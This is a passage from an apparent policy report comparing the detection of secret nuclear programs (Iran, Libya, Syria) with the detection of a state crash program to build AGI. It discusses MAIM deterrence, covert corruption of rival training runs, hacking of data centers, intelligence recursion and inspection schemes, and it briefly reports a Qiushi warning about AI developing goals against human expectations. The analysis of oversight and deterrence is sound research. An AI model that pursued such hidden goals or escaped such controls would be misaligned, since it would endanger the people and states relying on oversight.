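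It is hard to tell that a secret program has stopped. Analysts first have to know what the program was doing, because they cannot notice the end of work they did not know about. They then have to rule out other reasons why the signs disappeared. The government may have moved the work, as the Soviets probably did when Bitterfeld stopped distilling calcium, or hidden it better, or the engineers may have finished it.

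Silence alone could not show whether Iran had halted its nuclear weapons program or was hiding it better, because either would produce silence. According to American press reports in December 2007, analysts also had notes and intercepted conversations in which Iranian military officers complained about the order to stop. These complaints suggested a real halt, because people rarely complain in private about losing a project they still have.

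Iran could have staged those complaints, and the reports describe a special review that looked for deception. An analyst who put the chance of a halt at 20 percent might think such complaints 40 percent likely if the halt was real and 4 percent likely if it wasn't. The complaints would then raise his estimate of a halt to 71 percent. If he raised the 4 percent to 10 percent to allow for deception, his estimate would rise only to 50 percent.

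Iran also had a plausible motive. An Iranian opposition group had exposed its secret enrichment plant at Natanz in 2002, and American troops had invaded neighboring Iraq in 2003.

Much of the dispute came from a footnote that defined "nuclear weapons program" as work on weapon design and secret work on uranium, excluding the enrichment that Iran had declared as civilian. But making the fissile material is the hard part of building a bomb, and Iran was installing centrifuges at Natanz throughout 2007. A reader who missed the footnote could easily conclude that Iran had given up the bomb, but the agencies judged that Iran was at least keeping the option open. They had only moderate confidence that it had not restarted the weapons work by mid-2007.

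Critics also accused the analysts of overcorrecting for Iraq. A column in The Washington Times (2015) called the finding politicized and said the analysts had clung to it despite contrary evidence. The journalist Porter, who wrote *Manufactured Crisis*, attacked American intelligence on Iran from the opposite side, arguing that the assumptions behind the Iraq failure had also distorted the case against Iran.

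Later evidence mostly supports the view that Iran halted its coordinated weapons program in 2003. In 2015 the IAEA concluded that Iran had run a coordinated effort on nuclear weapons before the end of 2003 and that some activities had continued afterwards, but it found no credible sign of such activities after 2009. Iranian files that Israel stole in 2018 also describe a reorganization in 2003, though Israel argued that they showed a plan to preserve the work under other names.

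The second enrichment plant, at Fordow, is harder to reconcile with the estimate. Western governments exposed it in September 2009, and Iran said it had begun the project in 2007. If the plant was meant for weapons, Iran had, by the agencies' definition, restarted part of its program at about the time they wrote the estimate. Kemp considers small centrifuge plants like this very hard to detect (*The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, 2014). The agencies were right that the organized weapons effort had stopped, but "halted" was too strong, because the government kept its experts and went on building centrifuges.

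### How one mistake shapes the next estimate

Iraq hid a large nuclear program before 1991, and analysts then accepted weak evidence that it had started a new one. After that false alarm, American analysts became more cautious. The political scientist Cullen Nutt thinks this is a general pattern. According to *Article Review 119* (Bakich 2019), his theory is that an agency that has recently missed a threat takes far-fetched possibilities seriously and accepts weaker evidence, while one that has recently raised a false alarm wants conclusive evidence.

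Suppose officials think a miss is ten times as harmful as a false alarm, so they act when they put the probability of a secret program above 9 percent. If a disastrous false alarm leads them to think a miss is only twice as harmful, their threshold rises to 33 percent, and they would no longer act on an estimate of 20 percent.

Nutt tested his theory on Libya and Syria. After missing the 11 September 2001 attacks, the CIA put more effort into tracking A. Q. Khan, the Pakistani scientist who was selling centrifuge technology. That year American analysts correctly linked Khan to a Libyan weapons program, although they knew fairly little about what was happening inside Libya. In October 2003 the Americans and their partners seized a ship carrying centrifuges to Tripoli, and two months later Libya gave up its program. Israeli intelligence had missed the program completely.

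After its embarrassment over Libya, Israel watched Syria closely, including a mysterious building near the Euphrates. The CIA, which had been embarrassed over Iraq, monitored the same building but still believed that Syria had no nuclear ambitions. In 2007 Israel provided photographs from inside the building that showed a reactor and North Korean scientists. Even then, American officials had only "low confidence" that Syria had a weapons program.

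They had some reason for caution, since they had found no plant to separate the plutonium. But a secret reactor in the desert, built with North Korean help, is almost as hard to explain by a peaceful purpose as reactor-grade calcium at Elektrostal. The Israelis drew the better conclusion, that the reactor was for weapons, and bombed it that September.

Bakich raises a good objection to the theory. If the theory were right, the attacks of 2001 should have made American analysts quick to see links between Iraq and al-Qaeda, the group behind the attacks, but they remained skeptical. Libya is also a weak test. The CIA and its British partners had spent years cultivating sources around Khan, so they may have reached the right answer sooner because they knew more. New intelligence, rather than any lesson from Iraq, could also explain why analysts changed their view of Iran.

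Still, agencies could guard against the problem in the way Groves could have, by keeping their estimates separate from the threshold for action.

How readily governments act on intelligence also changes. *Improving the Role of Intelligence in Counterproliferation Policymaking* (Sokolski, 2018) reviewed eight cases and found that governments rarely failed to act because they lacked timely intelligence. American officials understood Pakistan's progress well but had other priorities. They moved much faster against South Korea's bomb project in the 1970s. Congress had found out that India used American heavy water to make its first bomb, which the State Department had denied. The White House wanted to avoid a repeat, so it pressed South Korea to stop almost as soon as the evidence came in.

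## What an outsider would have to detect in a project to build AGI

The American bomb project grew from a nearly inactive committee in 1940 to enormous plants within a few years, a change that a rival could have noticed. In late 2026, private companies are openly building the AI equivalent of those plants, and several say they are aiming for AGI. A government that decided to race for AGI could use what these companies have already built, so its rivals might have only a small change to detect.

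### How little a state would have to add

*Fortune*'s *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (October 2026) lists the largest companies' planned capital spending for 2026: about $220 billion at Amazon, up to $205 billion at Alphabet, about $170 billion at Microsoft and up to $145 billion at Meta. The total is up to $740 billion, compared with about $410 billion in 2025. Some of the money is not for AI, and many of the new chips will serve customers instead of training models. Smaller companies have also made large commitments. Anthropic disclosed about $895 billion in future spending, mostly on computing and infrastructure, in a securities filing of 2 November 2026.

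*Roadmap to a Roadmap* (Levin and Maas, 2020) calculates that the Manhattan Project and the Apollo program each took about 0.4 percent of American GDP at their peak, and puts the modern equivalent at $80 billion a year. The same share of today's economy of roughly $31 trillion would be about $125 billion. A secret program of that size would add 17 percent to what the four companies plan to spend, and they have raised their spending by about $330 billion in a single year. An outsider who watched only total spending could mistake a state program for ordinary growth.

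Levin and Maas reasonably thought in 2020 that only a few rich states could afford an AGI effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project, because no AI laboratory had even a few billion dollars a year to spend.

An order to build AGI would also be vaguer than an order to build a bomb. Stalin's order of August 1945 named a product, and a test would show whether the committee had made it. CNAS's *Rethinking the Global AI Race* (2025) points out that AI has no such clear endpoint. A government could tell its officials to win the AI race without specifying what they should build. A spy who copied that order still might not know whether the government had committed to AGI or just wanted more AI in its factories.

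### Forms the decision could take

A state could commit itself to AGI in at least four ways, and some would be much easier to notice than others.

| What the state does | What outsiders might see change | What could stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| Takes over or merges AI companies | Owners, managers, financial reports | Data centers, chips, most of the staff |
| Classifies the leading models | New releases and outside testing stop | Spending, buildings, power use |
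| Directs the country's chips to one project | Other users face shortages and higher prices | The total number of chips and their power use |
| Lets a company keep its best models for internal use | Perhaps slower releases | Owners, staff, buildings, products on sale |

**Takeovers.** A government would struggle to hide a takeover from a company's shareholders, lenders and customers. But part-ownership alone would be weak evidence of a crash program, because a government might want a stake for the profits. *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg 2026) reports that in June 2026 President Trump was open to the government owning part of the leading AI companies. Merging the research teams of two competitors would be much stronger evidence, because a government that only wanted profits would have no reason to do it.

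**Classification.** A state could classify only the newest model and leave older ones on sale, so customers might notice nothing for months. Independent evaluators such as METR would probably notice sooner. If they lost access to several companies' new models in the same month, classification would be a more likely explanation than competition between the companies.

**Directing chips.** The US government might be able to direct chips to its own project without owning anything. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) describes how it could use the Defense Production Act, which lets the president control the distribution of essential supplies and compel companies to accept defense contracts. By taking most of the computing power, the government could in effect ban large training runs outside its project. It is disputed whether the law allows this without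 the approval of Congress or the courts, and companies that lost their chips might sue, which would make the program public.

How easily an outsider could detect the project would depend heavily on where the government put the chips. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a hypothetical compound in the American desert that satellites could easily spot. Levin and Maas thought a state might instead secretly support private companies at many sites. A government that cared about secrecy would almost certainly choose the second option.

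**Internal-only models.** A decision to let a company keep its best models for its own researchers would be the hardest to detect. Companies already do this for a time, as Anthropic did with the model behind its 3-SAT result. A company may hold a model back because it is still testing the model's safety, has too few chips to serve it to millions of people, or wants to stop competitors from copying it. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities that its developers extracted from American models, and outsiders can't extract capabilities from a model they can't use.

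Outsiders could miss a sudden acceleration in a company's research even if the company never skipped a release. Suppose a company always releases a model six months after its researchers start using it, and its research then doubles in speed. For the next six months, the public sees only models from before the change, released on the usual schedule. In that time the company makes what used to be a year's progress, so the gap between its internal and public models doubles without outsiders seeing it.

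A government's part in a project to build AGI could be very small. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, notes that the heads of a few companies already decide when to release models that could affect millions of people. If one of them kept the company's best models internal, a government might only have to approve, promise to buy the results and keep quiet. The project would meet this report's definition of a crash program only if the government also gave it top priority and resources, but the government might make that commitment through a private meeting and a contract.

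### When a crash program makes sense

Levin and Maas argue that a crash program makes sense only once researchers can see a fairly clear path to the goal. If the United States had spent 40 percent of its GDP on military nuclear physics in 1932, it probably still wouldn't have had a bomb by 1935. Nobody had discovered fission, so nobody knew which factories to build. By 1942 physicists could divide the problem into parts that different teams could work on at the same time, such as separating isotopes and designing explosive lenses.

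They call this later stage the "runway". A field reaches it when its problem has enough "surface area", meaning enough well-defined parts for a government to speed up the work by paying more people to do it. They considered three possibilities for AGI:

- The runway lies ahead, because researchers still need basic discoveries.
- Researchers are already on it, and need mainly more computing power and data.
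- There is no runway, because AGI will come suddenly from one last idea that costs little to apply.

In 2020 they thought the first was the most likely. If the third is true, there may never be a crash program to detect.

A government can also misjudge how close it is to AGI. From 1983 to 1993, the US Defense Department spent about $100 million a year on the Strategic Computing Initiative, which Levin and Maas describe as a premature attempt at what we would now call AGI. A rival that correctly identified the American commitment would still have been wrong to fear the result.

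Recent evidence makes the runway much more plausible than it was in 2020. Levin and Maas proposed watching, among other signs, how far money can replace scarce talent. They pointed out that hiring twice as many researchers does not produce twice as many discoveries. But AI systems now do part of the research, and a government can get more of their work by buying chips. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (OpenAI, November 2026) estimates that in October OpenAI's agents completed, without help, 46 percent of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over a working year. METR's estimate of faster progress at Anthropic is further evidence.

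This is weaker evidence that AI can supply missing ideas. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79 percent of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25 percent of those that involved writing code to serve models, and someone had already defined these tasks. On 10 November 2026 Anthropic told investors that it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress, but it based this on its overall rate of progress and the models it expected to build, not on what it had observed from current models. So money can now buy a good deal of AI research, but we don't yet know whether it can buy every step to AGI.

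Levin and Maas also suggested watching how well-informed people behave. A laboratory that suddenly seeks and attracts far more money has probably found a way to use it. The AI companies did this long ago. For governments, Levin and Maas proposed watching for an abrupt nationalist turn in AI policy and opaque funding for private partnerships. Either would have been striking in 2020, but governments now have ordinary military and commercial reasons for both.

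In 2020 the lack of persistent rumors was good evidence that neither the United States nor China had started a secret sprint to build AGI. Rumors are much less useful now that people routinely call commercial projects "AI Manhattan Projects".

A state that believes it has reached the runway may also start early because it fears that a rival believes the same. American scientists reasoned this way about Germany in 1942. The temptation to start early could be stronger if AI research is accelerating, because a government that expects the last stretch to take months has little time to check what its rival is doing.

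### The proposal for an American Manhattan Project

In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, published its *2024 Report to Congress*. The report's first recommendation was "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. All 12 commission members voted to approve the report.

The commission wanted Congress to let the executive branch sign broad, multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data center companies. It also wanted the secretary of defense to give AI equipment a "DX" rating, the highest priority in American defense purchasing, which obliges suppliers to fill those orders before others. The recommendation comes close to the definition of a crash program, although it has no budget or deadline. A DX rating would have been hard to keep secret because many suppliers would have learned of it.

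Commissioner Michael Kuiken told Axios (2025) that the project would have to work through contracts with AI companies and that the commission had left the details to the executive branch. He argued that everyone seemed to be heading toward AGI and that it was critical for the United States to get there first. The MAUD Committee made a similar argument about the bomb, and neither argument is evidence that a rival program exists.

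Congress has not publicly funded an AGI program of this kind, though comparisons with the Manhattan Project have spread. Gibbons recounts that Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025. That November, Trump signed an executive order creating the Genesis Mission to build AI for scientific research using government data and computers. The order compared the mission to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition, but its stated purpose was to speed up scientific discovery, not to build AGI.

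An analyst in Beijing who took these names literally would have raised a false alarm, but he couldn't safely dismiss them either. The public proposal showed that influential Americans wanted a crash program, and a president could adopt parts of the proposal in secret. It should have somewhat raised the analyst's estimate of the likelihood of such a program. Congress's failure to act in public should have lowered that estimate only a little.

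### Has China decided to race for AGI?

People who believe Beijing is racing can point to what Chinese companies are doing. *China races against US for AI's holy grail* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese developers are pursuing AI that improves itself. According to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), the Chinese company Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist has called self-improvement "a very plain idea".

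The Chinese state is also involved. The House Homeland Security Committee describes the release of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, as a deliberate strategy that Chinese state policy and capital support. Leading Chinese companies must help the government whenever it asks, so Beijing could give one of them secret orders without a takeover or a new law. China's secret project to develop chipmaking machines shows that the government is willing to run something like a crash program in a related technology.

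But most of this evidence doesn't show that a state has decided to build AGI. American companies pursue self-improving AI without orders from Washington, so Chinese companies could be doing it without orders from Beijing. China also needs advanced chips for its economy and armed forces whether or not it wants AGI.

The case that China is not racing to build AGI starts with what its officials emphasize. VandeHei (2026), in *Inside China's mind on AI*, describes them as focused on spreading AI through the domestic economy in ways they can monitor and steer. Thompson (2026), in *How China Thinks About AI*, recalls that several AI experts long insisted China was not "AGI-pilled", slang for convinced that AGI is coming and will matter enormously. Official statements are weak evidence, though, because a government with a secret AGI project would probably keep talking publicly about using AI in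 factories and hospitals.

Chinese companies' release of open-weight models is better evidence against a race, because a government seeking a decisive lead would have reason to stop its companies from giving their best work to foreigners. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, the releases are meant to make other countries dependent on Chinese AI. That would be a state decision, but not a decision to reach AGI first. Extracting capabilities from American models also fits a strategy of following cheaply better than one of getting ahead, since nobody can copy a model that doesn't exist yet.

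Suppose an analyst puts the chance of a Chinese crash program at 20 percent. He thinks Chinese companies would keep releasing strong open-weight models 90 percent of the time without a program and 50 percent of the time with one, since Beijing might use the releases as cover. Continued releases would lower his estimate to 12 percent.

Chinese companies may also be doing what their limited supply of chips allows. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes their focus on other kinds of progress partly to industry constraints and partly to Beijing's policy. If the constraints matter more, a better chip supply could produce an American-style race quite quickly, and the current focus on deployment would be a poor guide to China's later plans. Choyleva (2026), in *China is betting on spreading AI*, thinks China is pursuing both the most advanced AI and wide deployment.

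In November 2026, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's main theoretical journal, warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. The China analyst Matt Sheehan, quoted by jacquesthibs, calls this the strongest language on the danger to appear in such an authoritative outlet. The article makes it harder to argue that the Party has never considered very powerful AI. But it could signal caution as easily as ambition, and it did not call for slowing down. Four days later, after meeting Xi Jinping, Trump said they had agreed to work on joint guardrails for AI.

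Strong state support for AI and Chinese companies' growing desire for AGI explain the evidence better than a secret crash program does. These companies may be what jacquesthibs calls "AGI-pilled but not ASI-pilled": they take human-level AI seriously, but not yet artificial superintelligence (ASI), which would far exceed human ability. If the companies start to take ASI seriously, Beijing might too, and an outsider could have trouble telling when the change happened.

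### Detection and the threat of sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues call their strategy of spying and threatened sabotage Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War threat of nuclear retaliation. Under MAIM, a state that tried to dominate others through superintelligence could expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeded. They might begin by secretly corrupting a training run, then hack the data center's power or cooling systems, and in the worst case use missiles.

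*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes an "intelligence recursion" as the main trigger for sabotage. In such a recursion, AI systems do all the work of AI research, and each generation develops the next. Rivals would have to notice it early enough to act and distinguish it from ordinary AI services, since attacking a data center that only answers customers' questions could start a war for no reason.

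Hendrycks and colleagues think a single unknown flaw in iPhones or in Slack, a messaging program, would let a rival spy on most AI companies. States could also demand inspections by threatening sabotage. AI systems might one day inspect a data center's code on site and report only whether it was building a dangerous new model.

In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that chips and data centers are poor measures of a rival's progress toward AGI because a better algorithm can matter as much. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American officials. He adds that progress could come too quickly for spies to report it, or be spread over too many laboratories for them to watch. Spying could also provoke a crisis, because information that reveals a rival's progress can help the spy's own country catch up.

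In Arnold's example of a false alarm, American analysts see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is racing ahead, when it is preparing a nationwide cloud computing service. Checking for other buyers worked for the Bitterfeld calcium, but here it would not show what the chips were for.

In *Refining MAIM*, an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, David Abecassis makes two further objections. First, fully automated research is a very late trigger, and companies approach it gradually, so there may be no obvious moment to act. OpenAI's agents went from 23 to 46 percent on one set of research tasks in seven months, and it is hard to say what percentage would justify an attack. Second, the plan for inspections is circular. A state would have to threaten sabotage when its rival crossed a line, but it couldn't tell that the rival had crossed it without the inspections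 the threat was meant to secure.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without their proposal. In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Sarah Kreps also traces much of the danger to the long period of uncertainty before AGI arrives. Hendrycks and Khoja are right about this danger, but a government that has prepared to sabotage its rivals can do more harm in response to a false alarm than one that has not.

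Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections give a recursion months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave plenty of time to disrupt it. The nuclear record is less reassuring, because strong evidence of Stalin's crash program took 16 months to appear and evidence of Iraq's took five years. Modern spies can copy a company's messages far faster than analysts in 1946 could trace a railroad car, but they would have to find evidence much sooner than their predecessors did if a recursion took only six months.

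Hendrycks and Khoja also deny that deterrence needs a precise line. American generals have suggested that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and no rival seems to want to test that threshold. This is a good answer to the complaint that the trigger is vague, but it works less well if nobody can see the trigger. The victim of a cyberattack that shuts down a power grid will notice it, but a recursion could take place entirely inside a rival's data center.

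They partly answer the circularity problem. A state could start with mild interference and increase the pressure. A rival that still refused inspections and fortified its data centers would reveal its intentions. Refusal would be some evidence, but companies also refuse inspections to protect trade secrets, and a government may be bluffing, as Saddam Hussein was.

The standard of evidence for sabotage should be higher than the one Groves used. He responded to a possible German bomb by building an American one, which did not require attacking anyone on a guess. Suppose a mistaken attack on a rival's AI project would do half as much harm as missing a real bid for dominance. A government should then attack only if it puts the probability of a real bid above one in three. If its initial estimate is 10 percent, it needs evidence with a combined likelihood ratio above 4.5. Large chip orders and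 new data centers have ratios close to 1, so they would fall far short of that threshold.

Critics have suggested ways to rely less on last-minute detection. Abecassis would set the limit much earlier, at the making of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centers, which outsiders can monitor more easily. This would mean giving up or delaying some of the benefits of AI. An agreement to restrict AI research would still need people to look for cheating. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests using methods like those that uncovered secret weapons programs, along with sting operations to catch researchers willing to join a covert project. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* concedes that states might find a secret effort difficult to detect even with such methods.

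Other analysts want to reduce the harm from a missed warning. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose that the United States make its AI industry more resilient, drawing on the measures that stabilized the Cold War. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, likewise prefers mutual restraint and resilience to threats of preventive war. Nobody knows whether a country could withstand a rival with superintelligence, but a government that believed it could survive one would have less reason to attack because of an uncertain report.
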